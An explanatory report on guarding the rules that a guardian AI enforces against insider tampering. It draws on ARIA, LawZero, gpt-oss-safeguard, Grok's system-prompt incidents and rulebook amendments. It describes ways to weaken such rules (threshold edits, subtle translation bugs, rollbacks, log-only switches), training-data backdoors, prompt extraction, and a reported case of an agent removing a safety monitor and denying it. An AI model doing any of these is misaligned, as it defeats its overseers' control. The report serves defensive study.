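# Protecting the rules that a guardian AI enforces against tampering by insiders

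## What has to be protected, and from whom

A guardian AI is an AI system, or an automated system built around one, that enforces safety rules on other AI systems or on people. It may read a chatbot's replies before they are sent and hold some back, or check each command that an automated controller gives to a power station. Its rulebook is the approved set of rules it should enforce. Anyone who can alter the rulebook, or the machinery that delivers it to the guardian, can control what the guardian lets through. Others may not notice a change for a long time, because the guardian still blocks most of what it blocked before. People who disagree about what the rules should contain still share an interest in making sure that the guardian enforces the version they settled on.

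In computer security, this property is called integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, define it for AI systems as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise how the systems behave. They argue that it gets too little attention. Companies prevent outages because they lose revenue during them, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for preventing the theft of AI models, but nobody has produced an equivalent for tampering.

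### Two proposals and a system in use

One design for a guardian AI comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of an autonomous AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. Supervised by human experts, AI models would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and state the safety rule in terms of that model, for instance as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. Other AI models would search for a proof that the agent, once connected to the grid, stays within the limit. A formally verified program would then check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the models that search for proofs. But people would still have to trust the world model and the safety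 rule, so Dalrymple wanted teams of humans to audit the world models as the system's "root of trust".

ARIA has since moved away from the gatekeeper as its goal. It stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning part of the programme because Dalrymple had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would acquire many of the needed abilities anyway, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). In May 2026 Ammann, the new director, replaced Dalrymple's thesis with *Safeguarded AI*, in which timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely" and the aim is instead to make society more resilient. The £59 million programme has dropped a planned call for applications in physical infrastructure and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. It ends in late 2027. The new plan keeps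 the tools for writing specifications and checking proofs, and it still depends on whoever writes the specification.

Scientist AI is the project of LawZero, a non-profit that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns a probability that the statement is true. LawZero's training method never rewards the Predictor for what its answers bring about, in the hope that it will develop no goals of its own. When it serves as a guardrail, ordinary program code asks it how likely a particular harm is if another AI system takes some action, and how likely the harm is if the system abstains. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare these probabilities as log-odds. Writing p for the probability of harm with the action and q for the probability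 without it, the code withholds the action when

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)) > α

where α is a threshold that somebody has to choose. Suppose the Predictor puts the harm at 1 in 100 with the action and 1 in 1,000 without it. The difference, in natural logarithms, is about 2.3. A guardrail with α set to 2 blocks the action, and one with α set to 3 allows it. An insider, meaning a person or AI agent with legitimate access to some part of the process, could get the action through by editing one number and would never need to touch the Predictor.

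Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is itself dangerous. The proof does not cover people who deliberately put an honest Predictor to harmful use, and it assumes that nobody has curated the training data with hostile intent. LawZero's summary for general readers, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also excludes deliberate misuse. In September 2026, Riehl reported the project's new funding in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, giving the amount in Canadian dollars. LawZero has no finished product yet. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, relayed the doubts of critics who expect the approach to be less solid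 in practice or to arrive too late to matter.

Simpler guardian models are already in use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two language models that anyone may download and run. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, then returns a judgement on whether the content breaks the policy, along with its reasoning. A video-game forum, for example, might supply a policy on posts about cheating. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies on topics such as dangerous challenges and violent roleplay, free for developers to adapt. The models only classify content, and the developer decides how to act on the result. OpenAI's help pages list them as a research preview for use on the customer's own machines. Inside the company, a related tool called Safety Reasoner also blocks content. By October 2025 it was blocking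 unsafe images and video as other models generated them, and in some launches safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing power.

### Four places where a rule can sit

With gpt-oss-safeguard, the rule is text that the model reads at run time. Mozilla.ai offers the model as part of a software library, and its documentation page, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, says that the written policy becomes the system message, the standing instruction that a language model receives before the content. Anyone who can edit that message can change the rule from the next request onward. Tampering is also easy to detect if someone can obtain the text actually running and compare it with the approved version.

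A model can also learn rules through training, as OpenAI's main reasoning models learn the company's safety policies. With traditional classifiers, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from the labels without seeing the policy itself. After training, the model contains no text of the rules to compare with an original. Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned training examples leave no obvious trace in the finished system. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret cue, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

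ARIA's design puts the rule in a formal specification that a verifier checks mechanically, which leaves little room to reinterpret the rule unnoticed. The design doesn't prevent someone from weakening the specification itself, because a proof that a system meets a weak rule is still valid. Relatedly, Ammann points out that anyone who receives a proof from elsewhere needs good reason to believe it concerns the system in question and not another one.

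The rules can also be kept in firmware, which is software stored in a device's hardware. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar design, in which a controller stands between an AI system and, for example, a car's steering and brakes. A security chip in the controller lets only software with a valid digital signature run, and the rules are signed too. To change a rule in this design, an insider has to get a new file signed and then get it onto the device.

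Working systems combine these arrangements. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI has run small, fast, trained classifiers first and sent only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. An insider who made a classifier less sensitive could leave the written policy unchanged, but Safety Reasoner would never apply it to the content the classifier missed.

### One rule from draft to enforcement

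The authoring pipeline covers every step from proposing a rule to enforcing it: drafting, approval, publication, translation into machine form, signing and installation. In a hypothetical example, a water utility lets an AI agent run its treatment plants, and a guardian AI checks each command the agent sends to the pumps. The utility wants this rule: "The agent may not set the chlorine dose above 4 milligrams per litre unless the operator on duty confirms."

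When an engineer drafts the sentence, an insider can tamper with it almost openly, by adding "except during maintenance" or by defining "operator on duty" in an appendix so that it covers an automated account. Neither change breaks a procedure, and the attack succeeds if the reviewers only skim the draft.

A committee of five then approves the rule. The insider can show the committee one version and file another, record the consent of a member who was absent, or change the list of people whose consent counts. Next the utility publishes the rule so that staff and regulators can read it. Someone who controls publication can post the approved text and send a different one to the next stage, so that outside readers check a document that no machine uses.

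Translation is harder for the committee to supervise. A programmer, or an AI agent, turns the sentence into code, a prompt, a specification or a set of training examples. An attacker could change the 4 to 40, but a careful reader would catch that. A subtler change would make the rule compare 4 with the size of each increase rather than with the resulting dose, so that two increases of 3 milligrams both pass. Approvers who cannot read code cannot see this. Wang and colleagues would let experts write rules in near-natural language and have an interpreter program produce the formal version. Programmers would then no longer translate each rule, but the interpreter would also need protection.

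Signing a file makes later changes detectable, but an insider with access to the signing machine can alter the file first and then give it a genuine signature. Wang and colleagues' design therefore keeps the signing machines offline and switched off except while someone is signing.

At installation, technicians copy the signed file to the plants. An insider can leave one plant out, or carry out a rollback by reinstalling last year's file, which allowed 8 milligrams and still carries a valid signature. The insider might also switch the guardian from blocking commands to only recording them.

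Most of these attacks don't change the text the committee approved. A utility that locks the document in a safe therefore protects very little unless it can also show that each later step started from the previous step's output.

### Who might change it

A lone employee usually has access to one or two steps and knows which checks are weak. That was enough for someone at Elon Musk's company xAI to change the instructions of its chatbot Grok without approval in 2025. The usual safeguard is a two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to take part in any critical act.

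A company's computers treat an outsider with stolen credentials as an employee. Banerjee and Aarne open with a hypothetical case set in late 2028, in which Chinese operatives trick staff at an AI company into giving up their passwords, use several engineers' accounts to study how the company filters its training data, and then flood public code repositories with poisoned text that the filters miss. The company discovers the damage nine months after releasing the model. An audit trail helps less against such a thief than against an employee, because it records the victim's name. A second approver helps if the thief doesn't also have that person's credentials.

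A faction is a group of insiders acting together. It is hardest to guard against when it includes the organisation's leaders, who can appoint the approvers, dismiss those who object, and rewrite the procedure before they use it. An engineer also has the usual reasons to follow their instructions.

The remaining attacker is an AI agent that maintains the pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, among the main threats to integrity. An agent that drafts rules, translates them, runs the tests and installs the result has more combined power than a careful organisation would give any single employee. Adding a second agent may not help if both run on the same model, because they may share the same flaw. Ammann hopes for tools that let a small human team audit a much larger fleet of agents, and lists as an open question whether frontier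 models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

### What the basic tools do

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the file changes the hash. If the committee records the hash of the rule it approved, anyone can later compute the hash of the installed file and compare the two. The comparison shows whether the file changed but not who changed it, and it is only as reliable as the committee's record of the hash.

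A digital signature also shows who approved a file. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the file and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can use that value to check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. Wang and colleagues stress that cleverness alone does not help a forger, and estimate that 8 billion people, each with a 128-core processor, would need about 6 × 10^47 years to find a 256-bit key by trial and error. This estimate covers only guessing. The scheme's security also depends on unproven mathematical assumptions and on the secret key staying secret.

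Under k-of-n approval, a change takes effect only if at least k of n named parties approve it. If three of five must approve, a thief who steals two keys can't make a change, and the utility still can when two approvers are ill. This protection requires the approvers to be independent. If all five keys are kept in one office drawer, for example, anyone who opens it can approve a change alone.

A transparency log is a public record that anyone in charge can add to, but nobody can remove or rewrite an entry undetected. Outsiders can detect such changes because they keep fingerprints of the log and can compare them with later versions. The defences used in software distribution show this mechanism in detail. A log makes it hard to change the rules secretly, as long as the guardian accepts only rules that appear in the log and somebody reads it, but it does not prevent a bad rule from being added.

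### Tampering and corruption

All of these tools work best against tampering, which is a change made without authority. Corruption is a change that the proper approvers did approve, after someone captured them through pressure or money, or appointed them. A signature can show whether the keyholder approved a file, but not why. Once a faction holds enough keys, every device will install its rules as readily as any others. Wang and colleagues assume that humans can define a reasonable set of safety rules, which leaves out the problem of captured rule-writers.

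Bengio acknowledges the gap. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero is assembling a prominent board for that reason. LawZero has also described its non-profit form as insulation from market and government pressure, as Riehl notes in an article that also reports C$300 million in funding from two governments. The funding does not establish whether the board is independent, but it shows why every organisation, however good its cryptography, still has to consider who could pressure the approvers.

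Changes that would have been tampering can also become corruption if an insider first alters who approves them. If an insider at the water utility replaces three of the five approvers with friends, that edit is tampering, but every change the friends approve afterwards has formal authority. The list of approvers and the number k therefore need at least as much protection as the rules about chlorine. Banerjee and Aarne's definition, "secret or unauthorized", covers a little more than signatures do, because it includes a change that the leadership ordered and hid. The useful measures against corruption are mostly publicity and approvers who answer to different institutions, so that a faction has to capture several.

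### Hard to change, hard to repair

Every protection against tampering with the rules also makes them harder to correct. If a change needs approval from k of n approvers, it takes k colluding approvers to force a bad change through and n − k + 1 to block a good one, whether they refuse or have lost their keys. When three of five must approve, both numbers are three. Requiring all five means that a bad change needs all of them to collude, but one lost key prevents any change. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so with a fixed group of approvers, making bad changes harder to force through also makes good ones easier to block.

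Operators need to be able to change the rules quickly, for safety as well as convenience. OpenAI often starts a new product under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. It values Safety Reasoner because updating a policy is faster than retraining a classifier. Wang and colleagues also keep their rules updatable and require them only to be sufficient for current and near-future risks. An emergency procedure with fewer signatures would help an honest operator act quickly, but an attacker would look for it first.

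One compromise is to let a single person tighten a rule but require several people to loosen it. This may work well enough for a chatbot that discusses weapons, but at the water utility it is less clear which direction is safer. Too much chlorine can harm the people who drink the water, but a tighter limit on chlorine can also harm them during an outbreak of disease.

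## Grok's instructions changed without approval, 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has its own app and also replies publicly to users of X, Elon Musk's social network. xAI said that an employee changed Grok's instructions in February 2025 without asking anyone, that someone bypassed the company's review process to change them again in May, and that a software update in July accidentally restored instructions the company had retired.

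xAI delivers some of its safety rules through the same channel, the system prompt, although Grok is not a guardian AI. In its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards because they carry high-priority instructions to refuse help with serious crimes. The company also trains its models to refuse and runs separate filters for questions about weapons of mass destruction. Someone who deleted a line from the prompt would therefore remove only one of several protections, but could do so without changing the model.

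### One text in front of every conversation

The system prompt, also called the system message, is where gpt-oss-safeguard receives its written policy. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, explained in 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide* that companies often add this text without showing it to users, and that models can react unpredictably when it conflicts with their other instructions.

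A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next on its own, so software sends the prompt with every request. The prompt normally comes from one central copy, so a single edit reaches every user at once. Nobody has to retrain the model or install a file at each site, as the technicians at the water utility would. Once a company knows about a bad edit, it can undo it just as quickly.

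### February: a line the reviewers missed

xAI released its Grok 3 model on 17 February 2025. Within days the chatbot was telling users that Musk was a leading source of misinformation. One user asked who spread the most disinformation on X and told Grok to print all the instructions it followed in answering, as eWeek reported. The printed list included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

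Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, confirmed that the line was real. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee had pushed the change, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin did not name the employee, but said that they had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said that Musk was not involved at any point. According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, former xAI engineer Benjamin De Kraker publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review.

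Babuschkin said that code reviewers had missed the line. If so, a second person at xAI did review the change, but not closely enough to catch it. The line reportedly went live as part of a larger update, which would have made it easier to overlook.

xAI removed the line once users complained. The company did not say when the employee had added it, but the complaints appeared by 23 February, so the line can have been in Grok 3's public instructions for only about six days. Babuschkin took the episode as evidence that xAI's openness worked, since the company had left the prompt unprotected and users had found the problem. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the same prompt told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this was only meant to keep the text from slipping into ordinary answers. At that time, in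 any case, outsiders could read the prompt only by getting the chatbot to repeat it.

Grok's answers then changed again. When The Decoder repeated the question about misinformation in April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 said the largest source was difficult to identify, even when the reporter rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested the company might be using other controls, such as further training, which leaves no text to publish. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about such controls. Outsiders still don't know why the answers changed or whether anyone intended them to.

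### May: the review that someone got round

On 14 May, Grok began telling users about the far-right conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what they asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it.

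xAI explained itself on Thursday night. Its statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the reply bot on X had taken place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against the company's policies and values.

The statement gives a start time to within minutes but no end time. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour lasted several hours on the Wednesday, and by Thursday someone had deleted many of the posts. xAI had restored the earlier prompt well before it told the public what had happened.

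xAI said only that the change got through because its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". So there was at least one way to change the live prompt without going through that process. xAI has not said what it was, whether anyone else saw the edit before it went live, or whether its systems recorded an approval. It has not published the inserted text either.

xAI also did not say who was responsible. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* attributes the phrase "rogue employee" to xAI, but the phrase is not in xAI's statement. Grok used it in a joking reply to a user. In the statement, xAI promises to stop "xAI employees" from editing the prompt without review, which implies that an insider was responsible but does not state it. Many people suspected Musk, who had shared a post about murdered white farmers in South Africa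 the day before. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide* shared the suspicion but acknowledged that there was no proof.

How to classify the case depends on who was responsible for the change. If an employee acted alone, it was clearly tampering. If someone with the power to approve the change ordered it, the word "unauthorized" would be misleading, and stricter review of employees would not address the problem. xAI investigated itself and released no evidence that would let an outsider tell which happened.

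Grok's explanations are weak evidence of what happened. Its response to the columnist Zeynep Tufekci was that it had instructions to accept the genocide claim as real. Its later response to a reporter, for Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025), was that a training update had given the topic too much weight, which contradicts xAI's account. A language model can often repeat text in its input, as Grok did in February, but it has no special information about how that text got there and may invent an explanation.

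The inserted text may also have affected answers on other subjects. On 15 May Grok expressed doubt that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. xAI attributed the answer to the same unauthorised change, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. The Decoder suggested this may have happened because the prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general.

### July: text missing from the public record

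xAI announced three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers store code along with a dated history of each change, and the public could comment on every change to a prompt. It would add further checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. And a monitoring team would work at all hours to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

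The first serious test came within eight weeks. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). A few days later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, looked at the published prompt and guessed that the new line was to blame (*13 posts tagged "xai"*, 2026). His guess was reasonable on the public evidence, but two days later xAI gave a different cause. The company said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July it had updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives its input. The update added a set of retired instructions to the prompt and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes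 for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of the added lines told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

The line that xAI blamed had never appeared in any version of the prompts published on GitHub, as Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. The published file had led Willison to the wrong line.

xAI did not describe the July change as unauthorised, and nothing in its account suggests an attack. The effect resembled a rollback, in that retired rules came back into force, although nobody had signed either version. An insider who wanted to alter Grok could use the same route on purpose. A reviewer who checks only the prompt file will approve it, correctly, while code elsewhere adds another paragraph.

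Instructions alone may not explain what happened. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that changing the prompt can't push other companies' models into racism of this kind. Willison agreed, and added that even if the prompt did trigger the behaviour, xAI must have been less careful about the safety of the model itself. Musk had written on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". These explanations may all be partly right, since an old instruction, a permissive model and provocative users could have combined to produce the behaviour. If so, nobody could have predicted it from the prompt alone, even with a complete and accurate copy.

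### The remedies since then

Publishing Grok's prompts has sometimes let outsiders see what xAI changed. A week after the antisemitic posts, xAI found that the new Grok 4 model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. The company changed the prompt to forbid this and posted the edit on GitHub, where Willison (2025) could quote the new wording and link to the dated change. He could also see the three words that xAI later added to another of that week's fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much longer rulebooks for their models, but xAI published text that it said it sent to the model.

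In early 2026, when Grok was producing large numbers of sexualised images of women and children, reporters could read its safety guidelines on GitHub. The guidelines told Grok to assume good intent and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* also reported that xAI had last updated them two months earlier, despite the urgent fixes promised in Grok's public statements. Readers could not tell whether xAI had left the live instructions unchanged or had changed them without updating the published copy.

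This ambiguity comes from the way xAI keeps the files. Willison concluded in July 2025 that staff updated the public collection by hand, and he urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use. The collection was still online about a year after its creation, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, which describes its contents as templates in the Jinja2 format. Templates have gaps and conditions that other code fills in, so even an up-to-date one does not show the whole text that the model receives.

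In July 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, released the code and prompts of its programming assistant, Grok Build, after users discovered that the tool could upload their private files to xAI's storage. Willison found that xAI had posted everything as a single change, so outsiders could read the current instructions but couldn't tell when each one had been added or how the text had developed.

The further checks on edits are harder to assess because xAI has never described them. The company's revised framework, xAI (2026), which took effect on 30 June, includes insider threats among the dangers its security must address and says that staff get only the access their roles require. It still lists system prompts as a safeguard, but it does not say how many people must approve a change to a prompt, and it does not commit xAI to publishing its prompts. xAI may have good internal checks, but a review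 that covers only prompt edits might not have stopped the July update, which was a change to code.

The July instructions ran for 16 hours, longer than the several hours Platformer reported for the May behaviour. xAI may not have had the monitoring team fully in place by July. The 2026 framework lists automated alerts, employee reports and public comments on X as ways of finding incidents, so the company still relies partly on its users to point out problems.

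### Whether the published prompt is the prompt in use

Automatic publication, as Willison proposed, would solve the problem of staff forgetting to update a file. To catch a case like July's, the publishing program would also have to copy the final text sent to the model, including anything other code had added. That text can contain a user's private messages, so xAI would need to separate out its standing instructions before publishing them.

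Even then, xAI would control the publishing program. A company that wanted to mislead the public could send one text to GitHub and another to the model. A hash would not rule this out if xAI alone computed it. Someone independent would need enough access to the running system to confirm that the hash matched the text in use.

Users can try to extract the prompt and compare it with the published one. This worked in February, when Babuschkin confirmed what they had found. But a prompt can include an instruction to hide part of itself, and a model can refuse or make mistakes. In July 2025 a user of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, could not get it to show its prompt, though Willison later thought a display fault might be responsible. A match between the extracted and published prompts therefore proves little, though a mismatch is a good reason to ask questions.

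In May and July, people noticed strange answers and then looked for a cause. A user found the February line by asking Grok for its instructions while asking about the subject that the line was meant to suppress. The May edit was conspicuous because it put South African politics into conversations about baseball. If the same person had told Grok to lean slightly towards one side, and only when asked about South Africa, each reply might have looked like an ordinary error or a matter of opinion. Nobody knows how many such edits any company's chatbot has had, because the public record contains only the ones that people noticed.

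Grok's mistakes were also visible to an unusually large number of people, whereas almost nobody would see those of the guardian AI at the water utility. If an insider weakened its chlorine rule, the operators would see only that the plant was running without interruptions. To detect the change, they would have to inspect the rule the guardian was running or regularly send it test commands that it should refuse.

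## How OpenAI and Anthropic change their published rulebooks

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI introduced its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it many times. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. These documents were written for general-purpose assistants, not for a guardian AI, but they show more than any other public AI rulebooks about how a company revises its rules while people depend on them.

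### How OpenAI amends the Model Spec

The Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. In the version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), root-level rules come first, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System-level rules, which only OpenAI can set or vary, come next, followed by instructions from developers (customers who build applications on the model) and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. Moving a rule to another level therefore changes who can override it, even if its wording stays the same.

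In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, observed that whoever is at the top level of an earlier version of the Model Spec can change the other rules. OpenAI holds that position, so a great deal depends on its internal procedure.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises its rulebook. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the text or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Dozens of people have contributed wording. Most changes start with public feedback, problems found in testing, a revised safety policy or a new product.

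With so many readers, a lone employee would find it hard to add a sentence unnoticed. But OpenAI does not name the approvers or say how many must agree. Outsiders therefore don't know k or n in k-of-n approval, and cannot tell how many people would have to collude or whether the chief executive could overrule all the approvers.

OpenAI also treats it as a serious bug when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, and it may fix the bug by changing either the model or the Spec. Changing the Spec is reasonable when the Spec is at fault, but an insider who had secretly altered a model's training could hope that colleagues would later change the Spec to match.

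The public record is good by industry standards. OpenAI announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it had put the source text in a GitHub repository and given up its copyright. The repository has a changelog, and full versions have their own dated web addresses. OpenAI warned that it would not write a blog post for every update, but its *Model Release Notes* summarise the revisions of September, October and December 2025 and August 2026. Three of the four summaries mention minor edits without listing them.

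GitHub uses a program called Git, which computes each change's identifier partly from the identifier of the previous change. If OpenAI rewrote an old change, all the later identifiers would differ too, and anyone who had kept a copy could see the mismatch. The public-domain licence lets anyone keep and republish a copy.

A date typed on a web page is weaker evidence of when a rule changed. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an automated collection, recorded a ChatGPT note dated 29 October 2026 on that day, but didn't record the Model Spec note with the same date until 6 November. Either OpenAI posted the Model Spec note late under the earlier date, or Releasebot missed it for a week. The delay didn't matter this time because OpenAI had already announced the revision on its blog, but an independent record like this could be important in a dispute over when a rule took effect.

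### One amendment, from root level to user level

In September 2025, after releasing an agent that could act on a user's behalf, OpenAI added a principle called "Control and communicate side effects" to its rulebook. The model should prefer actions that can be undone and disclose any irreversible ones it takes. For example, an agent that tidies a shared folder would archive old files instead of deleting them.

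On 29 October 2026 OpenAI moved this principle on side effects from root level to user level, so users and developers can now explicitly override it. The change was easy to miss. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented the revision as a reorganisation around five values, the first of them faithfulness to human intent. The release note mentioned revised guidance on side effects but not that users could now override it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) covered the new values, the retired style rules and the decision to call the model "GPT", but not the move to user level. The part of the announcement summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also omitted the move, referring only to adjusted "behavioral defaults".

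The repository's changelog recorded the move in one line. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed it while comparing the old and new texts, and was sorry to see it. According to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model that Mowshowitz consulted, the move made no functional difference, given what users could already do. The same revision also tightened the rules in one respect, adding a root-level rule that requires GPT to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

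An outsider can learn from public sources how the wording and level changed and when, but not who proposed the move, who approved it, whether anyone objected, or what testing preceded it. Constantin notes that a week before the revision, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. It is also unknown whether anyone raised that incident when the approvers discussed side effects.

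Outsiders also cannot trace their own influence. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes, and that around 1,000 people took part in its early pilot studies. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, examined the records of four urban-planning AI projects with public participation and found mostly narrative accounts, which make it hard for a reviewer to connect a contribution to a change. Mushkani proposes a ledger that gives each contribution an identifier and links it to the resulting change and to a test that engineers can rerun on later versions. A similar ledger for the Model Spec could link each amendment to its proposer and approvers. Publishing their names would show a faction exactly whom to pressure, but OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing the approvers' roles and the number of votes instead.

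### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was essentially a list of principles. Anthropic replaced it partly because Claude struggled to apply its guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The new text explains the reasons behind the rules at length. Anthropic uses it to generate synthetic training data, as The Decoder reports, so an edit to one paragraph could affect many training examples.

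Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI about who wrote its rulebook, which it calls a constitution, but less about who approves changes. It credits Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, as the main author, and Joe Carlsmith, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky as the other principal contributors. It also lists several Claude models as contributors, which makes them insiders who helped write a text that will shape their successors. The constitution does not specify who must agree before Anthropic changes it.

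Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has little version history. The label on its pages, "January 2026", could not distinguish two editions issued in the same month. Anyone may keep and republish the text, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, has put it in the public domain. However, comparing the 2023 and 2026 texts would show little, because Anthropic replaced the whole document at once.

Anthropic's published constitution has also not always matched the text used to train its models. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got the model Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its own character and values. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had trained the model on the document and intended to release the full version. Until January, then, the published constitution dated from 2023, while a model on general release had been trained on a different text. Anthropic wrote the current constitution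 for its mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

The constitution goes further than most corporate policies in dealing with insiders. If the people and organisations that instruct Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. An employee acting alone does not have that authority, and Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If Claude sees strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should openly withdraw its help and become passive.

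Claude should do the same if the official processes engage in "extreme misconduct", so the constitution covers corruption as well as tampering. Even in these cases, Claude may not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* describes Claude as a "conscientious objector" that can refuse harmful requests, including those from Anthropic.

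Limiting Claude to refusal makes sense because a model that fought back would be dangerous if it misread the evidence of misconduct, and an attacker could forge evidence to provoke it. But this means Claude does nothing to stop a faction from retraining it, and a faction that controls training can first delete the constitution's passages on refusal. Those passages are most useful against an insider who needs Claude's cooperation, for instance to write poisoned training data. Even then, Claude has to judge from the conversation whether an instruction is official, and the constitution does not specify which committee or signature makes an instruction official. Anthropic also says it has internal mechanisms to stop its own official channels from training or deploying Claude harmfully, and wants to make them easier for outsiders to trust, but the constitution gives no details of them.

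OpenAI has moved somewhat in the same direction. According to Mowshowitz, the company's October 2026 revision adds a section under which GPT should support human oversight and report signs that it has been compromised.

### What the law requires when a safety framework changes

No law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to explain publicly why it amended its model's rulebook. The disclosure laws mainly cover safety frameworks, which govern the companies rather than their models. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what precautions it must take before releasing a model. OpenAI's staff use the company's Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, while the Model Spec covers how the model should behave, such as refusing to help build a bomb.

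California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its framework rules apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and after amendments it closely follows California's law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

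| | In force | Duty when a framework changes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Closely follows SB 53 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
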